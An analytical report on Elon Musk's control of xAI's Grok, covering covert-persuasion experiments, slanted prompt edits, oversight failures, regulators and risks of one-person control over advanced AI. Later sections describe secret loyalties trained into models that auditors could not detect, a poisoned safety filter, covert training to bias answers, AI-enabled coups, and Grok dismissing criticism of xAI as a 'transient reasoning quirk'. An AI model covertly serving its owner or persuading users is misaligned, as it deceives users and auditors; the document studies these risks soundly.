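People rarely use a chatbot to have their minds changed, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. The paper opens with Grok's "white genocide" replies as an example of the danger. The researchers built a chatbot on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this in a sentence or two when a conversation touched on a topic like jobs or taxes.

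After eight weeks, this had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect on this question could be zero. A broader index of three questions showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

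The covert argument had so little effect partly because it rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. After adjusting for people who never received the argument, the effect on the index was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument received it more than twice as often, but their views shifted no more than other participants' did.

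The 1-point and 21-point figures were also measured after different delays. People answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, but might have seen the last covert argument weeks before. Among participants who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as a causal estimate, since these participants may have differed in other ways. They also cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so it is unknown how much of the 21 points would have lasted another month.

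The result is also hard to apply to Grok because people on X often bring up politics themselves, while Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for an opening. Politics came up in 38% of the public exchanges that Bobek and colleagues studied. By comparison, a broader category that included policy and social issues made up less than 6% of American private chats with Anthropic's Claude in September 2026. A lack of openings therefore protects Grok's public users much less than it protected the people in the experiment.

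A smaller test in the same study more closely resembles asking Grok about a contested subject. Paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced account or a more positive one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The immediate effect was about half that of the open argument about basic income, although the topics and questions differed. Slanted answers to people's questions may therefore change opinions considerably more than a remark slipped into a conversation about something else.

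Even with the restrained version, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages. An owner who pushed harder would presumably lose more users, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

### Experiments with Grok's fact-checks

The most direct evidence on Grok comes from a survey experiment in which Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions divided along party lines when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Musk's reputation may limit Grok's influence on people who distrust him, although the experiment can't separate his reputation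 from Grok's own.

Whether this influence is good depends on how often Grok is right. On 100 posts, its verdicts agreed with human fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 64% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study, with 188 posts, in which the rates were nearly equal, at 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the humans. Grok was thus not much worse than another human checker. But these figures are averages, and an owner's influence would more likely show up on a few subjects.

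*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether deliberately slanted fact-checking chatbots change people's trust in political headlines. It used OpenAI's GPT 5.1 rather than Grok, gave it a left-wing or right-wing outlook, and restricted its searches to news outlets on that side. Across two studies with 705 Americans, the bots changed people's trust even when the bot's politics differed from the participant's own, and also when the bot was wrong. The effect of wrong answers is more worrying for Grok, since it suggests that people don't need to share a chatbot's outlook to accept its mistakes. However, participants had to talk to the bot before rating each headline again, whereas X users can scroll past Grok's replies.

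No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading Grokipedia changes anyone's opinion of a politician. Researchers could easily run one by showing some people a governor's Wikipedia article and others the Grokipedia article, then asking both groups whether they would vote for the governor.

### From individual answers to an election

In October 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 8% of Americans ask chatbots for election information. If they all voted and all used the same slanted chatbot, and it raised a candidate's support among them by 1 point, the candidate's share of the whole electorate would rise by 0.08 points, or 8 votes in every 10,000.

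This calculation discounts for exposure twice. The 1 point from the experiment is already an average over people who mostly saw little or no covert argument, while the 8% have raised the subject themselves. The calculation could instead apply the 1 point to chatbot users in general, or a larger shift to the 8%. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

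| People affected | Shift among them | Shift in the whole electorate |
|---|---|---|
| The 8% who ask about elections | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| The 8% who ask about elections | 21 points | 1.7 points |
| The half of adults who use chatbots | 1 point | 0.5 points |

The middle row is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that every answer works as well as an open attempt at persuasion and that the effect lasts until election day. If the 21 points faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 3 would remain after some months, and the electorate would move by roughly 0.25 points. All three rows also assume that one company has the entire audience. If a fifth of that audience used Grok, its effect would be a fifth of the figure shown.

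Basic income was also an easy subject on which to change people's views, because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. Grok's audience reduces its effect further, since the people who ask it for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. In the midterm test, Grok mostly recommended Republicans when it could search. That can't convert people who already planned to vote Republican, though it might make them more likely to vote. OpenAI's model mostly recommended Democrats, so it would push its users in the other direction.

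Even the smallest estimated shift could decide a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of about six million. A shift of 0.08 percentage points there would have been about 4,800 votes, or about 960 if Grok had a fifth of the audience. But hardly any races are that close, and nobody could reliably predict which ones would be.

The effect of repeated exposure is less clear. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign that the effect was building up, but people may use the same assistant for years. The sum also leaves out everyone who gets Grok's text second-hand. If ChatGPT cites a Grokipedia biography in an answer about a candidate, the person who reads it is not in any count of Grok's users.

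## Whether sole ownership made the difference

Musk's control of xAI explains Grok's record only if a company under more ordinary control would have behaved differently. Reviewers, directors, customers and governments can object to a change in a model, but some can block it before release while others can only get it reversed after users notice. In 2025 very little prevented bad edits to Grok, and public exposure led to most of the corrections. Musk's position accounts for part of that, but some of the failures could have happened at any careless company.

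### Reviewers and other staff

Internal review had the best chance of preventing the edits, but in February it let through the line that hid criticism of Musk, and in May somebody bypassed it. Both failures could have happened without a sole controller, since any company can let one employee change a live prompt alone. Requiring a second person to approve each edit fixes this and takes little effort.

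By contrast, staff seem to have added the published July instructions to satisfy Musk. A reviewer looking for unauthorised edits has no reason to stop one that the owner wants, so even an excellent review procedure could have let the same lines through. A reviewer who objected anyway would have had nobody above Musk to appeal to.

The engineer Devin Kim came closest to preventing the damage. His lawyers say he was warning his supervisor about Grok's biases before the Hitler posts. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the complaint also says he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the posts. If that is accurate, xAI took the subject more seriously after the public saw the problem. Kim left in September 2025 and says he was fired for his warnings. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal,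 2026) reports that he now heads an AI safety think tank. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer, almost certainly Kim, described Grok's risks to the New York City Council in October 2026. His objections reached the public about a year after he first raised them.

New Mexico makes a similar allegation about a different fault. It has sued Musk personally, along with his companies, over sexual images that Grok made of real children, and it alleges that warnings from staff went unheeded (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)). Both accounts come from parties suing the company, but if they are right, xAI's staff foresaw problems that they couldn't prevent.

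### What became of the promises of May 2025

After the "white genocide" episode, xAI had promised published prompts, stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

xAI was the most open about its system prompts, at least at first. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. Only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none. Anthropic's disclosure covered its consumer apps but not its API, whereas xAI had even published text that it inserted before API requests. The roughly 900 unreadable words in Grok's API requests in October 2026 therefore look like a step backwards, although an old public file may still resemble them.

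By then the public prompts were apparently out of date. xAI did release the complete code of Grok Build, its tool for programmers, in July 2026, including the main prompt. But *13 posts tagged “xai”* (Willison, 2026) points out that xAI published everything in one batch, so outsiders can't see how the prompt had changed.

Even when xAI published changes to Grok's instructions as promised, this could not prevent much. The company invited comments on every change but never offered to wait for them. The July line about politically incorrect claims took effect at about the same time it was published, and Grok was praising Hitler two days later. A week's delay between publication and use would have given critics a chance to object to the new line, but not to the old, unpublished instructions that xAI eventually blamed.

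The promise on review is harder to judge. Less than eight weeks after making it, xAI released the update that revived those old instructions. The promise concerned edits to the prompt and this was a change to code, so the new procedure may not have covered it, or reviewers may have seen the update and approved it. xAI hasn't explained which. However, none of the later episodes in the public record involved an edit that xAI called unauthorised, which is mild evidence that the new checks stopped employees from acting alone.

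Monitoring did badly in its first serious test. Value The Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes xAI's statement from the evening of 8 July, which said the company had acted since "being made aware of the content". A team watching the answers should have noticed a neo-Nazi trope that Grok was repeating more than once a minute.

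xAI may have had only a small team monitoring Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety staff consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. That is too few to keep one person on duty at all hours, which takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks. The monitors could have belonged to another department, but with so few safety staff, it is hard to believe that xAI assigned many people to monitoring.

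### Users, customers and investors

Users caught all five episodes of 2025, usually within hours or days. Detection by users has the best record of any check, though it works only after the fact and depends on the fault being obvious. Anyone could see that Grok shouldn't discuss South Africa in reply to a question about baseball, but a user who gets one slightly slanted answer about taxes has nothing to compare it with.

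Users can also push in the other direction. Musk reads complaints on X and sometimes answers them, and several of those he took up came from people who thought Grok was too left-wing. Users who agreed with Musk could reach the person with the most power over the model, but those who disagreed had to rely on a public scandal to get changes.

Commercial pressure should favour balance. In a survey by Andy Hall and his colleagues, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted, according to Free Systems. However, customers had little visible effect on Grok's politics. The US Defense Department awarded xAI its contract within a week of the Hitler posts. Businesses that used Grok through the API could already get a version without the editorial instructions, which removed their main reason to complain.

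Users had more influence when a fault affected them directly. In July 2026 programmers discovered that Grok Build could upload everything in the folder where they ran it. One reported seeing it upload passwords and private documents. The company switched the feature off, Musk promised to delete the files, and the code was released within days, according to Willison. The company had again fixed a problem after it was exposed, but it acted quickly, on a matter where Musk had no known opinion to defend.

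No public account describes xAI's board or investors objecting to any of the edits. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, announced her departure the morning after the Hitler posts, but NPR notes that she didn't connect the two. Since the 2026 share sale, outside shareholders who dislike Grok's answers have been able to do very little besides sell their shares.

An owner can also remove checks that already exist. Soon after buying Twitter, Musk got rid of an advisory group and much of the trust and safety staff. Many other technology companies also cut such teams, but a chief executive who answered to other people would have had to justify the decision to them.

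### Governments and courts

Turkey reacted fastest. On 9 July 2025, the day after the worst posts, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults carry up to four years in prison in Turkey, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The ruling covered 50 posts, and the transport minister told a broadcaster that there was no total ban yet, though many headlines described the ruling as a ban on Grok. X deleted some of the posts and hid the others from readers in Turkey. A court later ordered a block on Grok's whole account on X, but X had not carried it out when bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* was published.

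Turkey's court order against Grok is a poor model of a check on an owner, because it protected President Erdoğan from a chatbot's rudeness. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes the order alongside the blocking of the country's leading LGBTQ+ website and a fine for a journalist whose posts had supposedly insulted the president. If xAI had responded by training Grok to be polite about Erdoğan, the model would have reflected his preferences as well as Musk's.

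The European Union moved much more slowly. On 9 July, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate (Agence Europe, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*), and a German member of parliament called for sanctions. The Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a technical meeting the following week (Kolodny, *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*), but it did not open a formal investigation of Grok until 26 January 2026, more than six months after the posts. By then, users had been getting Grok to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle cites an estimate that the resulting images included at least 23,000 of children.

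The legal basis is the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It contains one of the few preventive checks available to any government. A platform must assess a new function before launch if it would seriously change the platform's risks, and must send the European Commission the result. One question listed in the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) is whether X did this for Grok.

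X has filed three annual risk assessments, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it. The case was still open when she wrote in December 2026, and the Commission had not yet said whether it agreed.

A finding against X might do little about political slant. The Act covers risks to public debate and elections, but the Commission's announcement mentions illegal content, violence against women and harm to people's health. The duty to report in advance suits a new image generator that takes months to build, but it is a bad fit for prompt edits, which an engineer can make in minutes.

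A voluntary EU code of practice, which xAI has partly signed, comes closer. Its safety chapter commits developers to give regulators the system prompt and a description of the principles a model should follow, which instructions take priority, and which topics it should refuse. An official with those documents could have compared the May and July prompts without relying on xAI's public copies.

European law has made X change its behaviour at least once. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, mainly over blue checkmarks that could mislead users, and in July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). By then more than two and a half years had passed since the investigation began, and the case had nothing to do with Grok. X is still trying to have the fine annulled. *EU vows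 to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department backed X's case in September, so Musk's companies have their own government's support against a foreign regulator.

French prosecutors are pursuing Musk personally. Their inquiry began with suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and now includes sexual images generated by Grok. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April 2026, and in May the prosecutor asked judges to put him and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had earlier called the investigation politically motivated. A criminal court can punish a sole controller only for a crime, and giving a chatbot conservative opinions isn't one. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably protect that choice from any government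 interference.

### What other developers have written down

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the version of 29 October 2026, which follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this version, a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. xAI has published prompts and test results for Grok but nothing comparable in scope.

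A public rulebook lets a critic show that an answer breaks the company's own rules, but the company can still rewrite them. The October version also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, on the reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. That may produce better answers, but it is harder to show that a company has violated a general value than a specific instruction. And the spec did not keep GPT from recommending Democrats almost every time it chose a party in the midterm test.

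OpenAI's board can dismiss its chief executive, which could not happen to Musk at SpaceX. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for reasons unrelated to any model's politics, but took him back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Even when a board has the power to act, employees and investors may stop it.

Control of Anthropic is also concentrated, though not in one person. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the directors. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a joint company. Public shareholders have almost as little say as they do at SpaceX. The main difference is that a founder who wanted Claude to adopt his opinions would have to contend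 with the six other co-founders and a board that outsiders mostly choose. Nobody knows how well this would work under pressure, since there is no public case of the trust blocking a change to a model, and the company can amend the trust.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. Because the rules address models that disobey people, they would do little to stop an executive with strong political opinions from instructing a model to follow them, since that is also human control.

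All these documents describe what a model should do in more detail than who can change it. An outsider who reads OpenAI's five values still can't tell whose approval an engineer needs before adding a sentence about abortion to ChatGPT's prompt, or whether a senior executive who wanted the sentence could overrule a refusal.

### Similar failures without a sole controller

Several of Grok's worst failures have counterparts at companies that no single person controls. Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler less than a day after its release on Twitter in 2016, once users had worked out how to provoke it. Google's image generator drew Black Founding Fathers in 2024, when Alphabet's two founders together held most of its votes but neither had a majority. The same month, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it did not pick either one. Google quickly fixed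 that answer and suspended Gemini's pictures of people, but the public had noticed both faults before Google did.

Slant doesn't require a sole controller either. Americans in Hall's survey saw a noticeable left-wing lean in every major model except Gemini, and the makers of those models have very different owners. Chinese chatbots are a stronger case, because a company's ownership makes little difference when the state decides the answer. Rules in force since August 2023 require these chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When asked about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, they commonly either refuse to discuss them or repeat the government's position.

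These cases suggest that Musk's ownership doesn't explain everything that went wrong with Grok. Companies of every type release models without enough testing, then fix them in a hurry. A chief executive without special voting rights could also ask for a new line in a prompt, since boards don't normally review prompts.

Some of the changes to Grok followed Musk's stated complaints, which has no known parallel in the Gemini affair. Sole control also mattered after the July failure, when xAI soon restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. An independent board could have asked whether Musk's wishes should still shape the prompt. It might well have decided that they should, but nobody at xAI could ask and insist on an answer.

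Musk's ownership probably affected the direction of the changes to Grok, and xAI's persistence in them, more than how often Grok malfunctioned. This judgment is tentative because it relies on comparing xAI with a handful of companies that are much harder to observe.

### Ownership or personality

Musk argues with Grok in front of a huge audience. Another executive might send the same complaint in a private message, and if the staff changed the model, outsiders would see at most a shift in its answers. Most developers publish no prompts, so nobody could repeat the New York Times test on their models. xAI's relative openness in 2025 makes it look worse than a company that made similar edits and published nothing.

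xAI was also a very young company in a hurry. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a small prompt edit could push other companies' models into racism, and took this as a sign that xAI was less careful about safety. If he is right, some of the difference between xAI and its rivals comes from haste rather than ownership, although the owner also decides how much haste to allow.

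Counting complaints would help to separate Musk's character from his power. An executive's personality mostly affects how often he complains, while his control over the company should mostly affect how often a complaint leads to a change. Suppose Musk complained about 40 answers in a year, and a matching change followed within a week in ten cases. If a chief executive with an independent board complained about 20 answers and got five changes, the rate would be 25% for both, and Musk's extra changes would come from complaining more. If the other executive got none, ownership would look much more important. The count would have to include private complaints, so nobody outside these companies can do it yet.

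Meta offers a partial test because Mark Zuckerberg also has sole control, through a majority of its votes, but doesn't publicly criticize its chatbot. Meta cut back its fact-checking after the 2024 election, and in April 2025 it said its new Llama 4 models gave strongly slanted political answers about half as often as Llama 3.3. Zuckerberg may have quietly intervened, or Meta may have been responding to the new government or trying to improve the product as usual. Anyone can download the weights of both versions, so researchers could ask them the same questions and see whether the answers moved toward the centre or toward opinions that Zuckerberg has expressed.

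A change of controller at SpaceX would be more informative. If Musk's Class B shares passed to someone with different politics, the company would have a different owner under the same ownership structure. If Grok's answers then began to follow the new owner's opinions, that would be strong evidence that the ownership structure made the difference. If they stopped following anyone's opinions, Musk's character would be the better explanation. The reverse test, with Musk running an AI company that could dismiss him, is less likely to happen.

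Kim's lawsuit might produce useful evidence sooner, because a court can order xAI to hand over internal messages. Those messages might show that a change Musk requested went ahead after a reviewer rejected it. They might also show that nobody objected because the staff thought he was right about the media. In that case, an independent board advised by the same staff might well have approved the July prompt too.

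## What the incidents imply for one person controlling far more capable AI

People who worry about Grok are often worried about its successors. They argue that in 2025 Musk could change what Grok told people, that some changes followed his wishes, and that the checks mostly worked only after the public had seen the result. They infer that if one person controls a far more capable AI, which does research or runs government services as well as answering questions, that person will probably shape its values too.

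### The inference step by step

Nobody at SpaceX can overrule Musk on Grok, and that will also be true of the company's future models. But the 2025 episodes show only that xAI could change Grok's answers, not that it could give a model a lasting preference, because in the summer tests the slant mostly disappeared when the editorial prompt was removed. There is newer but modest evidence that Grok's weights now have a slant on subjects such as migration.

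The evidence that changes followed Musk's wishes is good for the July prompt and much weaker for the other episodes. One good case shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. A more capable AI would give an owner more reason to interfere. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) points out that the incentive to influence a model grows with the stakes of the decisions people use it for. But other people would also have more reason to resist. A government may take a close interest in the values of a system that plans its military operations, for example, even if it ignores a chatbot's opinions on tax.

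Exposure worked as a check on Grok because xAI could delete the posts and restore an old prompt. It would work less well on an AI that had already transferred money or shut down a power station. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) is still somewhat hopeful about social safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means a future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. It argues that people's misuse of AGI depends heavily on who has access and who monitors them. Outside risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm could therefore help. The weak checks of 2025 could be strengthened, although a sole controller has little reason to do so unasked.

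### Where a political slant is weak evidence

The least certain step is inferring the goals of an AI that acts on its own from a chatbot's answers, partly because companies will probably train the two differently. In the Forethought research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson expects much of the training of future systems to consist of tasks in automated environments, such as programming problems, where software scores the result. This would reward habits like making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require, and a rater's opinion of the news media would have little influence on it.

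Suppose a company uses an AI agent to choose its suppliers. The agent's answers about abortion would not help anyone predict whether it will pick a firm that Musk owns over a cheaper rival. Whether an agent shares all its owner's opinions or has no political slant, it could favour the owner in every negotiation or choose the cheapest supplier.

A slant may also be superficial. The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks advises xAI, reports that training can reduce a model's political bias without changing what the model believes. If so, a company could probably also train a bias into a model without changing its beliefs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite several studies in which a small amount of further training undid behaviour that developers had trained into a model.

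Whether a model favours its maker matters more to how it acts as an agent than its opinion on taxes does. Finke and Casper tested for this favouritism. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. On their scale, 0 means a company's models treat its bad news like anyone else's, and 1 means they are entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also favoured their own makers, and for all four companies the result was far too strong to attribute to chance. The researchers found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

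In one example, a prompt gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI, and told it not to hedge. Grok answered "No changes needed" and called the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable.

The pattern doesn't match which companies have a sole controller. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed favouritism although neither company has a sole controller, and models from Meta, which does have one, showed none. Finke and Casper also can't tell whether the companies intended the result or caused it by accident, or whether it emerged from training in a way nobody chose. Still, a test like this measures something closer to the disposition that would matter in an agent than a political quiz does.

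### How far one case should move a reader

Grok is one product with one owner, and a short Bayesian calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much that limits the inference. The first hypothesis is that most sole controllers meddle, and each has an 80% chance of visibly bending a model toward his own opinions. The second is that most leave their models alone, and the chance is 30%. An undecided reader starts by giving each hypothesis a 50% probability.

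Researchers studied Grok because of what had already happened, so Musk was not a randomly chosen sole controller. If he had been, finding that he had meddled would raise the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and its probability from 50% to 73%. Suppose instead that there are three sole controllers and the public would have heard about any of them who meddled. The chance of hearing about at least one is 99% on the first hypothesis (1 − 0.2³) and 66% on the second (1 − 0.7³). The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 60%.

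Evidence about the quieter owners could easily reverse this. If researchers established that the other two had not interfered with their models, the probability of the first hypothesis would fall to 18%, because it is much more likely under the second hypothesis that exactly one owner in three would interfere.

The evidence weakens again when we move from chatbots to far more capable AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a sole controller would shape such a system's values if the first hypothesis is true, and a 30% chance if the second is. The undecided reader, who now gives the first hypothesis a 60% probability, should then put the overall chance of such shaping at 54%, up from 50%.

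The shift is larger for a reader who only wants to know what Musk would do, because how he came to public attention doesn't change what happened at his company. Suppose changes like those of July 2025 had an 80% chance of occurring under an owner who wants to shape his AI's values and a 30% chance under one who doesn't. A reader who started out 50% confident that Musk was the first kind of owner should then move to 73%. With any reasonable numbers, the Grok episodes are better evidence about Musk than about sole controllers in general.

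### The argument from precision

Outsiders noticed most of the changes to Grok because they went wrong. The July update would have attracted much less attention if it had made Grok blunter without also making it praise Hitler.

Better alignment methods should make such failures rarer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many of these methods already seem to give designers fine control over a model's behaviour. One is post-training on ratings. Another is representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Neither method depends on the trait being good. Anthropic researchers developed constitutional AI, in which a model gives the ratings according to written principles. They acknowledged in 2022 that the method could also make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

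An owner might want a model to play down one newspaper's reporting on his factories. Adding a line about media bias to the prompt, as xAI did in July 2025, could affect answers on any subject in the news. A more careful company could write several thousand questions about the factories and reward answers that give the newspaper less weight. It would add many unrelated questions on which the answers should stay the same, train the model, and test it on medicine, elections and sport. If anything else had changed, it would adjust the examples and try again. These are ordinary steps in making a model safe. A user who asked about accidents at the factories would get a slightly more favorable answer, with nothing in it that would show it had been altered.

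Precise control would therefore remove an accidental safeguard, which is that the owner cannot get what he wants without embarrassing himself. Statistical tests could still detect slants that no reader would notice, as they did in comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. But these tests are slow and expensive, whereas users caught the "white genocide" replies within a day at no cost. If every model in Finke and Casper's study discussed every story with every prompt, the researchers had to score about 108,000 answers.

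It is uncertain how soon owners will have this much control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few methods and call their conclusion speculative. Users still regularly get around the restrictions that developers train into models, and research on emergent misalignment suggests that even narrow training can have broad side effects. However, xAI's clumsiness in 2025 may reflect haste more than the limits of the methods.

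A good reply to this argument is that the same methods would help enforce neutrality. If a company can make its model follow a rule exactly, it can publish a rule against favouring its owner and make the model follow it. Auditors could write a thousand test cases, and the company would have to explain each failure. In 2025 xAI could blame old code, and outsiders could not check. If a company had precise control over its model, its claim that a failure was an accident would be much less believable. Audits could also improve if researchers learn to look inside a model and see whether it gives one person's wishes special weight.

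The reply is right about what the methods make possible, but someone still has to make the owner publish the rules and let the auditors in. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation running it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment need not make misuse more likely if the AI serves everyone's goals, because nobody's interests are then left out. They add that this protection may not last, because anyone with sufficient access can retrain the model to serve somebody else.

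### Secret loyalties

Precise control would be most dangerous if an owner used it to hide whom a model serves. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. Replacing those people with AI systems loyal to one leader would remove this obstacle. The loyalty could be open, but the report also warns that someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve its users normally. A company's chief executive might do this to models that the government later buys. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

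*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more exactly. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and its users, operators and auditors don't know. The actor could be an executive, a company or a state. In the narrowest form, the model responds to a trigger with one fixed action, such as inserting a certain flaw into software when it sees a password. In the broadest, it looks in every conversation for ways to help the actor and decides for itself how to do so.

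Kwon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese model. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only question the resulting models failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking the models outright never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. It remains an open question whether anyone can train broad loyalties into a model with current methods.

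Kwon and colleagues' conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, cites Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions as an illustration of what a secret loyalty could look like. The searches don't meet the paper's definition, however. xAI said they were unintended, and Grok displayed them to anyone who opened its reasoning summary. The paper's abstract says the model "systematically" consulted one person's views, which overstates the evidence, since some users who asked the same question saw no such search.

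*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a category that fits better, loyalties that arise by accident. For example, a badly designed reward might make a model loyal to the chief executive although nobody wanted this. Grok 4 may have been a very mild case, but adopting someone's opinion on Israel is very different from working to increase that person's power.

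The "white genocide" edit was closer to a secret loyalty in that somebody made it deliberately and didn't tell users, but it promoted a political claim rather than a person's interests, and xAI could remove it by restoring the old prompt. There is no public evidence that xAI has trained Grok to serve Musk in secret. That is only slightly reassuring, because a successful secret loyalty would leave no evidence in ordinary use, whether in Grok or in any other developer's models.

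The conference paper suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as a published rule that a model should defer to its maker. Secret loyalties require technical defences. Kwon and colleagues recommend strict limits on who can alter a model during training, including executives. At a company that one person controls, such limits last only as long as that person accepts them. Musk would have a selfish reason to accept them, though, because an employee or a foreign spy could plant a loyalty to somebody else. In one study that Kwon and colleagues cite, 32 doctored training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a filter that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

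### Whether an aligned AI with one controller could turn out well

If the technical problems are solved and a very capable AI reliably does what its sole controller intends, one-person control could have the two advantages in Alexander Hamilton's classic case for a single executive. He argued in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that one person can act quickly and that the public knows whom to blame when something goes wrong. If a powerful AI starts to misbehave, one person with full authority can stop it before a committee could meet. But Hamilton was defending a president whom voters could replace and Congress could remove. Knowing that Musk is responsible for Grok is of limited use to people who have no way to hold him to account.

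Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues for obedient AI in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He thinks the world can cope with some AIs that are disobedient or obey bad people, as long as the great majority of the computing power that runs AI serves responsible actors and people work to give defenders an advantage over attackers. His argument supports obedience more than it supports having a single controller. If one person controlled most of that computing power, whether it served responsible actors would depend entirely on that person's character.

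The controller might be well-meaning. Davidson's note for Forethought observes that people often behave badly because they gain something by it. A ruler with secure power and enormous wealth would gain little from mistreating anyone and might become kinder. Having one decision-maker would also avoid some conflicts. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* acknowledges that quarrels and coordination failures are more likely when people with different values share power.

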